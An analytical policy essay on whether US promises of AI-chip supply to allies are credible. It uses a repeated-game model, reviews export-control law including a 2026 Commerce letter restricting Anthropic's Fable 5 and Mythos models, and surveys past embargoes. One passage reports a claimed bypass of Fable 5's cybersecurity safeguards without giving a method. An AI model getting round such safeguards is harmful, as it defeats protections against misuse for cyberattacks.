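A discount factor of 0.95 is well above either threshold. But the officials who decide may not be there next round, and may care little about what happens after they leave. Their effective discount factor is then 0.95 times the chance that they will still be deciding. If that chance is 0.8, the effective factor is 0.76, and keeping the promise is worth about 83, more than the 70 from breaking it. If the chance drops to 0.7, with the same patience and payoffs, the factor is 0.665 and keeping the promise is worth only 59.7, so the officials break it. With these payoffs, the ally needs a policymaker with at least about a 75% chance of still deciding next round.

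A penalty for breaking the promise can make up the difference. At 0.665, it has to be at least 70 − 59.7, or about 10.3. In a one-shot game, it would have to be 70 − 20, or 50. Reputation provides most of the deterrence in the repeated game, so a fairly modest penalty can make a promise credible. Washington could instead make the breach impossible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), on how the United States could promise not to exploit a decisive AI advantage over its adversaries, draws a similar distinction between costly signals and steps that remove the option.

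The assumption that the ally never comes back is strong, especially if other suppliers' chips are much worse. At 0.76, the ally would have to stay away for at least six rounds to make a breach unprofitable. If Washington expects the ally back after two or three rounds, the promise is not credible, even though the officials are likely to remain in office.

### How a dominant supplier gains by taking less

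So far Washington has taken either nothing extra or everything it could. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, show that a dominant supplier can do better by committing to take a limited share. Their main example is financial services, such as payment systems, which become more useful as more countries use them.

In their model, other governments first set policies that favour or discourage the dominant country's service. The dominant country then tells each foreign firm to accept its demands or lose access. With no limit on its demands, it takes the whole difference between what the firm earns with the service and what it would earn without it. Governments anticipate that they would keep none of the gains from using the foreign service, so they block it and build up their own, which leaves the dominant country with no firms to coerce.

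Suppose the dominant country commits to taking only a fixed fraction of what each firm earns with the service. Other governments allow their firms to use it only if the fraction is small enough. When they do allow it, they still tax its use somewhat, and the dominant country offsets the tax. Everyone gains compared with the case of unlimited demands, including the dominant country, which now collects something as long as the fraction is above zero.

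The result rests on simplifying assumptions. There are so many small, identical countries that none can bargain back, governments cannot change their policies after hearing the demands, and prices are fixed. Most importantly, Clayton and colleagues assume that the dominant country can commit, and show only that it would want to. Frieden (2026), in *Comment*, similarly interprets the Western institutions built after 1945 as a way to assure other countries that the United States would not unduly exploit its position. He adds that the Trump administration appears to believe this system does not serve American interests well enough.

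A limited charge also helps in the supply game. If Washington could bind itself to charge 15 a round and no more, the ally would keep 25 and build, and Washington would earn 35 a round. Even without a binding commitment, Washington has more reason to keep a promise that earns it more. At 0.665, where free supply was not credible, an announced charge of about 3.5 a round is enough to raise the value of keeping the promise to 70. This resembles Barro and Gordon's finding that a less generous promise can be easier to believe. But the ally must know the charge before it builds. Washington demanded 15% of H20 revenue after Nvidia had designed the chip and built up stock, so the demand looked more like hold-up.

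The ally can also protect itself. *A note on bilateral trade agreements in the presence of irreversible investment* argues, in reply to McLaren, that a small country can still gain from trade if it specialises only partly. In the supply game, suppose the ally spends an extra 5 on a design that would be worth 50 with another supplier's chips. It earns 35 if Washington keeps the promise and loses 15 if not, so it needs only 30% confidence to build. Washington can now extract no more than 50, so the minimum discount factor at which it keeps the promise falls to 0.6. At a discount factor of 0.665, the extra spending therefore makes the promise credible, which benefits Washington as well as the ally.

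Clayton and colleagues find that a dominant country loses a good deal of power when its control of an input falls only from 95% to 85%, because the extra 10 percentage points supplied by others give a medium-sized country an alternative source.

### Other deals and other allies

Allies usually need more from the United States than chips. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) traces a dominant country's power to its ability to make joint threats, such as withholding both semiconductors and access to dollar finance. A foreign firm or government gives in as long as complying would harm it less than losing everything the country threatens to withhold.

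In the supply game, suppose Washington can also withhold something else worth 30 to the ally. Washington can then demand 100 instead of 70, so the ally needs 60% confidence to build, and Washington's discount factor has to be at least 0.8. The promise that held at 0.76 now fails, although the chip deal is unchanged. Joint threats can also be useful to both sides, because they enforce promises that a court could not. An ally with more to lose has more reason to guard its chips, which lets Washington sell it more.

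Two allies can also agree that if Washington breaks its promise to one, both will stop building. At 0.665, keeping both promises is worth about 119 to Washington. Breaking one earns it 90 that round (70 from the victim and 20 from the other ally) and nothing later, so it no longer pays. But breaking both at once earns 140, which is more than keeping them. Shared punishment therefore works best when only one ally at a time is exposed, for instance because they build in different years.

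Even then, each ally has to resist a good offer from Washington while the other is holding out. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast argued in 1994 that medieval merchant guilds faced this problem when they boycotted a ruler, and needed ways to discipline their own members. Von der Fehr and Harbord reply in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (2011) that the guilds only needed the power to limit their membership. Modern trade partners often do not act together. Limão and Saggi point out in *Size Inequality, Coordination Externalities and International Trade Agreements* that many developing countries are too small to enforce concessions from large economies on their own, though they could as a group.

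### More than one decision-maker

The game assumes that the US government is a single actor with stable aims. Frieden doubts that analysts can know a government's geopolitical aims, because its statements and actions are partly strategic and different groups within a country define national security differently. He also argues that a threat of sanctions is credible only if the government can resist pressure from those at home who would bear the cost. Exporters who would lose sales are one such group.

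When several offices are involved, the promise's reliability depends on whether any one of them can halt shipments or all must agree to do so. Suppose each office independently honours the promise with a probability of 0.8. If any one of three offices can halt shipments, the promise holds with a probability of 0.51 and the ally should build. With four offices, the probability falls to 0.41, just below the 3/7 (about 0.43) the ally needs. If all the offices must agree to halt shipments, each extra office makes the promise safer. An ally should therefore find out who can delay a licence as well as who signed the agreement.

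Elections bring a related problem. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, models a country in which far-sighted and short-sighted governments alternate at random. The short-sighted kind pays for any surge in spending by taxing capital heavily. Investors don't know which kind they will face, so a far-sighted government has to offer them especially generous terms to make up for the risk that a short-sighted one will be in office. In Stokey's example, a simple cap on the capital tax does better than discretion once the chance of a short-sighted government exceeds about 40%. Below that, discretion does slightly better. Stokey notes that short-sighted governments can do much more harm when capital is expensive and long-lived, as a data centre's buildings and power supply are.

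The supply game works the same way. If the ally thinks there is a 60% chance that the government will break its promise, a reliable government has to add 5 to the ally's gain of 40 to persuade the ally to build, even though the government did nothing to cause that doubt.

A known last day in office is a harder problem, because the calculation with 0.8 assumes that policymakers always have some chance of staying on. An American president in a second term knows when it will end. In the last round, Washington would gain nothing later by keeping its promise, so it would break it, and the ally would not build. Washington would then have nothing to lose by breaking the promise in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The promise then depends on people who expect to outlast the president, such as career officials, members of Congress or a successor from the same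 party.

### Changed circumstances and mistaken accusations

A government sometimes has a good reason to break its promise. Suppose an unexpected chip shortage at home raises the gain from breaking the promise to 90 for one round. At 0.76, keeping the promise is worth 83, so Washington breaks it and permanently loses the ally. Both governments might have preferred an agreement that let Washington pause deliveries in a shortage and resume them later.

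Barro and Gordon examine such promises, which vary with events. In their model, a government in quiet times keeps inflation below what people expected, even though this does some harm, so that it can exceed expectations in an emergency without losing its reputation. Barro's example is the gold standard. Governments tended to leave it during wars, which did not necessarily break the rules, and their later return at the old rate probably helped make the system work. An exporting government could similarly resume delayed deliveries on the original terms.

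Outsiders can easily confuse a justified exception with cheating, and a government will be inclined to blame an emergency in both cases. Barro would therefore limit exceptions to well-defined events, such as major wars. Later models treat in more detail the separate question of how much discretion to leave beyond that.

An ally can make two kinds of mistake, and both weaken the promise. It may mistake an honest delay for a breach and leave. At 0.76, the promise fails if this happens in more than about 6% of rounds, because Washington then expects to lose the ally soon even if it keeps the promise. The ally may instead accept an excuse for a real breach and stay. If it would do so more than about 21% of the time, Washington gains by breaking the promise. An ally that becomes more forgiving to avoid the first mistake will make the second more often.

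Better information reduces both. Stokey describes work by Atkeson and Kehoe on a central bank that can either fix its exchange rate, which everyone can see, or control the growth of the money supply, which the public can only infer from inflation. When the public cannot observe the policy directly, it sometimes punishes a bank that has done nothing wrong. A bank that cannot bind itself may therefore prefer to fix the exchange rate, even if this gives it somewhat less control over inflation.

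Under case-by-case review, an ally waiting for a licence often cannot tell whether BIS is short of staff, has found a security problem or is waiting for a concession. A published delivery schedule, with a deadline for each decision and a stated reason for any delay, would make the cause easier to identify. It would also reduce the flexibility that officials value.

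## Find out how easily the decision can be reversed

In the supply game, officials with a 70% chance of still making the decision next round would break their promise unless they faced a penalty of about 10 for doing so. Legal procedure can provide some of that penalty. If officials need a vote in Congress or months of public consultation to change course, they may decide it is not worth the trouble, and opponents have time to organise. If they need only a signature, the law adds almost nothing to the deterrent of reputation. An ally should therefore find out what kind of document contains the promise and what it would take to undo it.

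### Why the usual procedure does not apply

Most federal agencies have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act when they write rules. They publish a draft, take public comments, explain the final version and usually wait at least 30 days before applying it. People harmed by the rule can then ask a court to strike it down as unlawful or arbitrary.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from almost all of these requirements. The exemption, in the U.S. Code under *Administrative procedure* (2024), covers both rule-making and judicial review. Officials must still offer a hearing before they impose a civil penalty, so an exporter accused of a violation has more protection than one waiting for a licence. The president must also give two congressional committees advance notice of any proposed change to the export regulations and explain the reasons,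 but the act sets no minimum notice period. The exemption also does not cover the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, so the Government Accountability Office could object to the press release on the Diffusion Rule.

The exemption helps to prevent stockpiling and lets officials act on intelligence that they cannot disclose. It goes back at least to the Export Administration Act of 1979, which, according to the National Academies, was the only major export control statute that kept Commerce Department decisions out of ordinary judicial review. But earlier export statutes had expiry dates, so Congress regularly had occasion to reconsider them. The 2018 act has none, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, adds that policymakers drafted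 the act broadly so that agencies could interpret it expansively.

A company can still claim that officials acted ultra vires, meaning outside the powers Congress gave them, or that they violated the Constitution. These claims are hard to win. In July 2020 the Commerce Department put Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, on the Entity List over forced labour, which the company denies. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit upheld a lower court's refusal to block the listing while the case continued.

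Donohue (2026) finds that courts have become less willing to defer to the government on national security and have narrowed the foreign affairs exception in the Administrative Procedure Act. This trend helps exporters less than other companies because Congress gave BIS a separate exemption, so BIS does not need the foreign affairs exception.

The Bureau of Industry and Security sometimes consults the public before deciding on a rule, though it has no obligation to. In July 2024 it invited comments on *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), a proposed rule that would restrict Americans' support for certain foreign military, security and intelligence services.

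### Seven instruments, from hardest to easiest to undo

| Instrument | Who must agree to undo it | Notice due | What a court can review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Both houses of Congress and the president, or two-thirds of each house | None fixed, but debates and votes are public | Whether the statute is constitutional and whether officials obey it |
| Published rule | BIS, usually after consulting other departments | Advance notice to two congressional committees | Only ultra vires and constitutional claims |
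| Interim rule effective on publication | The same as for a published rule | The same; the public comments afterwards | The same |
| Licence with conditions | BIS | None | The same |
| Negotiated deal | Either government, unless the terms provide otherwise | Whatever the deal provides | Usually nothing, unless the deal is an enforceable contract or treaty |
| Is-informed letter | The Commerce Department | None | Only ultra vires and constitutional claims |
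| Public statement | Nobody | None | Usually nothing |

How easily a negotiated deal can be reversed depends on its form. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, while a memorandum of understanding may not be binding. A deal also does not replace the licences needed to carry it out. Buyers in the Gulf still depend on individual licences, so their supply is no more secure than those licences.

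The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can revise, suspend or revoke any licence "without notice", and can stop a shipment that is already on its way, according to its *Revocation or suspension of licenses*. It has the same powers over licence exceptions, which let exporters ship some goods without applying, according to eCFR's *Protective administrative measures*. Even if an ally follows the conditions, BIS can revoke a licence because of an American interest that arises later, including a foreign policy interest, as it explained in an amendment to its *Export Administration Regulations*. A data-centre owner that has guarded every chip could therefore lose its supply because of an unrelated dispute.

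A published rule binds BIS little more than a licence does, because BIS can replace it almost overnight. An owner in Malaysia who had planned around the earlier rules had three days' notice of the November 2026 interim rule, hardly more than the holder of a revoked licence gets. But a rule change is public and affects every exporter at once, so officials can expect more protest than when they revoke one company's licence. They also have to draft the text and explain it to the committees. It is doubtful that this protest and work amount to a penalty of 10 in the supply game.

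The ranking can mislead, too, because officials can often defeat a commitment without undoing the document that contains it. If a rule lets a company export freely, officials can still stop that company with one is-informed letter. If a rule forbids exports, they can approve licences or stop enforcing the rule, as they did with the Diffusion Rule. The credibility of a promise or threat therefore depends on the easiest way officials can get around it. Even a statute protects an ally's supply only if it limits the power to send letters and revoke licences.

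### The letter of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with added cybersecurity safeguards. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring it, "until further notice", to get an individual licence before exporting either model to any destination or making it available to any foreign person, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States, unless they were lawful permanent residents, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The worldwide shutdown that followed also cut off American citizens, whom the letter did not cover.

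Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One was the 2018 act's clause on emerging technologies essential to national security, which expressly allows interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required". But according to the statute's text on FindLaw, the clause applies only to technology that the government has identified through a process involving several departments and a public comment period. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed that process.

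The other ground was a regulation on military intelligence that dates from an interim rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021). Under the current text, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, the agency may tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in China, Russia or certain other countries. The regulation includes a presumption of denial, so Anthropic had little reason to expect an application to succeed.

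The regulation can cover exports to friendly countries, since a buyer there might pass the item on. Access by every foreigner in the world is harder to describe as "specific exports". Mayer Brown calls using these grounds for a worldwide requirement unprecedented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that is-informed letters usually concern particular foreign customers and often come before public restrictions on those customers.

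It is also uncertain whether using a model counts as an export. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. According to the essay in the Harvard Law Review, BIS decided in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release of it. Commerce could reply that foreign developers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means collecting its answers in bulk and training their own model on them. But the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

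Congress has also acted as though BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House passed a bill that would let BIS control remote access. Even so, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers the legal basis plausible on its face. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify.

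### The security case and the objections

Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick's stated concern was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Rozenshtein summarises a fuller account from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which he compared to making a cyber weapon operable. In his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the letter was a last resort after the company refused.

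If the flaw was that serious, the speed and breadth of the letter made sense. Months of public comment would have left the model online and advertised that someone had found a way around its safeguards. The R Street Institute, a critic of the letter, points out that users can disguise their location, so an order limited to China and Russia would have been easy to evade. Foreign developers could have used the delay to distill the model, a danger Anthropic has often warned about. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding of a military-intelligence risk a factual basis.

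In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed the facts. It wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law. It had tested Fable 5 with the government before launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release.

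The R Street Institute objects that officials published no criteria and took no action on comparable models. It adds that a presidential order issued earlier that month had ruled out mandatory licensing of new models. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, so some observers suspected that the government had singled it out. Just Security suggests instead that, without broader AI safety regulation, the Commerce Department may have had no tool except one-off private orders.

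Outsiders cannot determine how dangerous the flaw was, because officials have not published their assessment. The lack of criteria matters more for credibility, because even if officials were right about Fable 5, other developers could not tell what would lead officials to send them a similar letter or to lift it. The four House members asked for the criteria and for the name of whoever would decide.

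### One department can act alone

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of BIS, defended the letter at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He testified that officials had acted on their own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for the technical assessment of models.

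The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Kessler told the committee that is-informed letters do not need their formal approval and that the June letter had not gone through interagency review. A single department can therefore cut off a foreign customer, even though supplying that customer can require several departments to agree. As in the supply game, a promise is less reliable when any one office can halt shipments.

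Kessler also described a benefit. The president's June order asks developers to share new models with the government voluntarily before release, and Kessler said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not. This threat is more believable because of the same power that makes a promise of supply less secure.

### A partial exemption, a withdrawal and a lawsuit

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter lifting the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5 remained under export control. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Approved organisations therefore had no assurance of keeping their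 access.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the diversion risk. Anthropic put Fable 5 back online with filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks, and at first some routine coding requests went to an older model. It also promised to give the government access to future models before release and to dedicate resources to joint research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The filters could support the government's claim that it wanted a specific flaw fixed, but the wider promises could look like concessions extracted from a company whose product was offline. Other developers cannot tell which mattered, and the department can send another letter on the same grounds.

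Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, had built its platform on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act.

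It also argued that the models were "informational materials", which an older sanctions law protects. The Harvard Law Review essay treats this protection as a limit on sanctions, not export controls. But the emerging-technology clause that Lutnick cited excludes technology covered by the sanctions law's exemptions, so the letter may be open to the same argument.

The court never settled these questions. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's lawyers dated 31 July. Anthropic was not a party to that case. Its own suit concerns the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk and was still pending in November, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

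Changji Esquel waited about two years for an appeals court to rule on a preliminary question, while the June controls lasted eighteen days. Officials can impose a short restriction, get the changes they want and withdraw it before a judge decides whether it was lawful. The right to sue therefore gives little protection to a business that cannot survive a few weeks without supply.

### Charging for exports

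The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State." The government may charge exporters for services, but the fee has to match their use of those services. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge of 0.125% of the value of exported cargo because value is a poor measure of how much an exporter uses a harbour. The government's 15% share of Nvidia's and AMD's China revenue also rises with the value of the goods, and it pays for no obvious service.

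The 2018 act also bans fees for submitting, processing or considering a licence application (in the U.S. Code pages that begin with *Administration of export controls*). The government could argue that a share of later sales is not an application fee, and that the companies agreed to pay it voluntarily. The second argument is weak if the companies could not have obtained licences otherwise.

The 25% tariff on the H200 formally avoids both bans. The president imposed it in January 2026 under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows import restrictions on national-security grounds. The government collects it as an import duty when the chips enter the country for testing, not when they leave. An exporter could argue that this is an export tax in substance, since the chips enter only to be re-exported. The government could answer that the duty is due on entry wherever the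 chips go next, though that answer would be weaker if chips that stay in the country were exempt. Nvidia would be the obvious plaintiff, but it needs licences from the same government.

These limits give foreign buyers some protection because officials cannot easily demand cash for a licence, though they can still ask for investment, a trade concession or a diplomatic favour. But the export-tax ban also makes it hard to openly set up a modest charge announced in advance, which made Washington's promise more credible in the supply game. A tariff is a poor substitute because the president can change it by proclamation.

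### A checklist for any announced commitment

1. Find the document. If the commitment exists only in a speech, a post or a letter that the buyer has not read, treat it as a statement of present intentions.
2. Check whether it promises delivery or only a review of an application. The H200 rule offers a review.
3. Identify the lowest-ranking official who could reverse it alone, and how much notice the law requires.
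4. Look for another instrument that could defeat it, such as an is-informed letter for a promise or a generous licence for a threat.
5. Read what officials have reserved the right to change.
6. Work out who could sue, on what grounds, and whether a ruling would come before the damage was permanent.
7. If money changes hands, find the law that lets the government collect it, and ask whether supply would continue if a court disallowed the payment.

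## Learn from earlier supply cut-offs and abandoned threats

When officials can reverse a promise with a letter, the main restraint on them is the business or obedience they could lose later. The supply game assumed the ally would never buy again, which made that loss total. Past cut-offs give a better idea of its size, but only after allowing for what would have happened anyway, since a supplier that loses customers after breaking a promise may already have been losing them.

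### Soybeans, 1973

A poor anchovy catch off Peru in the winter of 1972–73 left livestock farmers short of protein feed, and they turned to soybeans. American farmers grew about 70% of the world's supply. With prices rising fast and President Nixon trying to hold down inflation, the Commerce Department banned soybean exports on 27 June 1973. *U.S. Embargoes on Agricultural Exports* (Lipovsky, Grant and colleagues, 1983), a study for the US International Trade Commission, recounts that the ban lasted only until 2 July. Exporters then needed licences, which let them ship half of what they still owed on each soybean contract, until officials lifted all controls on 1 October. The controls lasted 96 days in total, as long as the H20 licence demand.

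Japan imported 97% of its soybeans, mostly from the United States, and Washington did not consult it before imposing export controls in 1973, according to *Trade Conflicts and Long-Term Consequences* (Colussi, Coppess and colleagues, 2025). In the popular account, Japan responded by funding a rival supplier, and an agricultural economist quoted by CNN (2019) believes the embargo "created the Brazilian soybean industry". Japan did help Brazil to farm the Cerrado, a savanna with acid soil that few people thought could grow crops. The two governments spent 68.4 billion yen on the programme. *Transformed Brazil as a Large Agricultural Country* (2011), a history by Japan's aid agency, JICA, gives the 1973 controls as Japan's motive.

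But the programme began only in 1979, and by its end in 2001 it had settled 717 families on 350,000 hectares, according to a joint evaluation by JICA and the Brazilian government. Cerrado farmers grew soybeans on 6.45 million hectares in 2000, so the programme's own land made up at most about 5% of that area. According to the evaluation, the programme also drew in other farmers, but that effect is harder to measure. Brazil's soybean industry had also been growing since the 1960s, with government help at every stage (Hillman and Faminow, *Brazilian soybeans*, 1987). The Agricultural Policy Analysis Center's *Japan's 21-year aid program helped put Brazil on the soybean map* lists the embargo fifth among the causes of Brazil's rise, after the breeding of varieties suited to the tropics. The center thinks Brazilians would have developed the Cerrado without Japanese money, but perhaps more slowly.

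Japan did not switch suppliers. Lipovsky and colleagues put the American share of its soybean imports at 88% in 1973 and 97% in 1982. For *International Policy Conflict*, Sorenson (1986) interviewed Japanese food and farm specialists and found that trading companies had soon abandoned their overseas farming ventures as unprofitable. The government's emergency stock would have lasted less than eight days. Yet everyone Sorenson interviewed said the embargo had a strong psychological effect, and Japanese farm groups used it to argue for protection from imports. One interviewee said Japan could not plan on buying more American beef because "some year you may decide we can't have any."

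The American share of world soybean exports fell from 80% to 61% in the nine years after the embargo, although the volume doubled between 1974/75 and 1982/83. The embargo probably sped up Brazil's contribution to that change, but nobody can say by how much. Japan gained from Brazil's soybean production even without buying much of it. JICA's evaluation estimates that if Brazil had grown half as many soybeans, higher world prices would have cost Japan another 22.3 billion yen a year.

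### Enriched uranium, 1974 to 1978

Most power reactors need enriched uranium, in which the isotope that sustains the chain reaction makes up about 3% of the uranium instead of the natural 0.7%. Until the early 1970s the US government had a near-monopoly on enrichment for reactors outside the Soviet bloc. From September 1973 it accepted only long-term contracts. Customers had to sign these eight years before they needed their first fuel and could cancel only at a heavy cost.

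By July 1974 it had signed such contracts for 166,000 megawatts of reactors, about a quarter of them abroad, according to *Nuclear Fuel Assurance* (Neff and Jacoby, 1979). Requests for another 91,000 megawatts were waiting, more than four-fifths of them from foreign customers. The plants could not supply everyone, so officials stopped taking orders and offered some of the remaining customers conditional contracts, which Nixon promised to honour "in any event". Of the 27 customers who signed, 25 later pulled out, some because they had taken over another buyer's firm contract.

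Closing the books broke few promises, since most of the disappointed customers had no contract. Congress went further in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, directing officials to renegotiate existing agreements and attaching new conditions to exports. The United States had agreed in 1963 to fuel India's Tarapur reactors for thirty years, but India, which had tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, would not accept the new conditions. American supply ended, and France took over in 1982. The European Community also resisted, but it was a much larger customer and kept its supply under presidential waivers.

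American companies made 86% of the non-communist world's reactor exports in 1970–73 and less than half in 1974–79, according to *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The American share of enrichment had fallen to 60% by 1983, according to *Uranium Enrichment* (Mahrenholz and Quasebarth, 1983), a report for the Congressional Budget Office.

However, the Europeans had begun to protect themselves against hold-up before the order books closed. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded one rival, Urenco, in 1970, and the French-led Eurodif followed in 1972. European utilities also began buying enrichment from the Soviet Union in 1970. Neff and Jacoby trace these moves to a fear that Washington would use its monopoly to help American reactor makers.

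Price mattered too. By 1983 the United States charged $140 per unit of enrichment because the law required it to recover its full costs, while foreign suppliers charged $100 to $120. Demand also grew more slowly than planners had expected, and GAO found American plants running at about 40% of capacity. The closure probably did most of its damage by sending customers to European plants that were already planned. GAO's 1980 report concluded, in its subtitle, that the effect of non-proliferation policy on exports "Could Not Be Determined".

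Competition improved the terms for buyers. In 1978 the Energy Department began offering a more flexible contract. One of its officials told the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, that the contract shared the risk between the government and the utility.

### Grain, 1980 and 1981

On 4 January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter suspended about 18 million tonnes of farm exports to the Soviet Union (GAO's *Lessons To Be Learned From Offsetting the Impact of the Soviet Grain* (1981)). He still honoured a five-year agreement that let the Soviets buy 8 million tonnes of grain a year without further approval. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Grain Embargo*, he cancelled mainly the extra 17 million tonnes that officials had approved at their discretion the previous October.

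The Soviet Union soon found other suppliers. Lipovsky and colleagues give its imports of wheat and coarse grains, such as corn and barley, in millions of tonnes:

| Supplier | 1977/78 | 1982/83 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11.2 | 6.2 |
| Canada | 2.1 | 8.9 |
| Argentina | 1.4 | 9.6 |
| European Community | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| All suppliers | 18.4 | 32.0 |

The American share fell from 74% in the last full crop year before the embargo to 19% in 1982/83. But American farmers found other buyers, partly because Argentina and Canada had less grain left for their usual customers. American wheat exports rose 24% over the same four years, while exports of coarse grains fell 7%. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Embargoes, Surplus Disposal, and U.S. Agriculture* (1986) concludes that the embargo changed who traded with whom but barely changed how much the United States exported.

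The trade commissioners disagreed about this evidence. Paula Stern cited a staff analysis that found the embargo had no statistically significant effect on American farm prices or total exports. The other three replied that the model left 46% of the variation unexplained on average, too much to show that the embargo had done no harm. To protect farmers, the government also bought and resold export contracts at a loss of $475 million and spent nearly $1 billion on grain that it could later sell.

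President Reagan ended the embargo in April 1981, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan. By then Moscow was securing supplies elsewhere, including at least 25 million tonnes from Canada over five years. In *Effects On The Ussr Of The 1980 U.S. Embargo On Agricultural Exports*, Zeimetz (1987) thinks uncertainty about whether Washington would renew the grain agreement may have discouraged Soviet buyers for the next two years. Zeimetz attributes weak Soviet buying after that to price and competition.

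In a new agreement in 1983, the Soviets promised to buy at least 9 million tonnes a year, but they insisted on dropping a clause that had let the United States stop sales when supplies were short. Congress had meanwhile passed laws to protect existing farm export contracts from future embargoes.

Washington had also asked exporters to pause grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1974 and 1975. A University of Illinois publication, farmdoc daily (2018), argues that the embargoes and pauses of 1973 to 1980 did more harm together than separately. But the American share of Soviet grain imports rose from 63% in 1973 to 69% in 1979, which does not support this claim for the earlier pauses. Those pauses were short, and a long-term agreement followed them.

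### The Siberian pipeline, 1982

The first three cut-offs stopped goods from leaving the United States, but in 1982 Washington tried to stop allied companies from delivering goods made in Europe. After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, Reagan barred American firms from selling equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. On 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that used American technology under licence, even if they had already signed contracts.

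Allied governments refused to comply. France ordered its manufacturers to deliver, Britain used a law against foreign interference in trade, and a Dutch court told an American-owned subsidiary to fulfil its contract. Washington punished several of the companies by cutting them off from American oil and gas technology. Reagan lifted the ban on 13 November, after 148 days, citing an agreement to work on tighter joint controls, partly through the Western allies' Cold War export committee. The pipeline was carrying gas by 1984.

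Caterpillar, which made pipe-laying machines in Illinois, reported that its share of the Soviet market fell from about 85% to 15%, with Komatsu of Japan gaining the difference. Komatsu was growing worldwide at the time, and a strong dollar made American machines expensive, but such a large reversal in one market is hard to explain without the sanctions. It is less clear how many European manufacturers designed American parts out of their products because of the sanctions, since they also had commercial reasons to do so.

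Of the four cases, the pipeline sanctions are the most similar to today's controls on foreign data centres, because they applied to foreign companies that used American technology. The sanctions also show that allies can defeat such a threat if they act together and already have most of what they need.

### The cost of a threat that nobody carries out

Each of these cases began with an actual cut-off. Uncertainty can also be costly when supply never stops, because it discourages investment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company must spend 100 to enter a market where it will earn 12 a year, and that it discounts future income at 8% a year. If access is secure, the income is worth 12/0.08 = 150, so the company enters. Now add a 5% chance each year that it will lose access permanently. The income is then worth

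12 × 0.95 / (0.08 + 0.05) ≈ 88,

and the company stays out. Access would still have about a 60% chance of lasting ten years, so the threat might never be carried out and yet would have stopped the investment.

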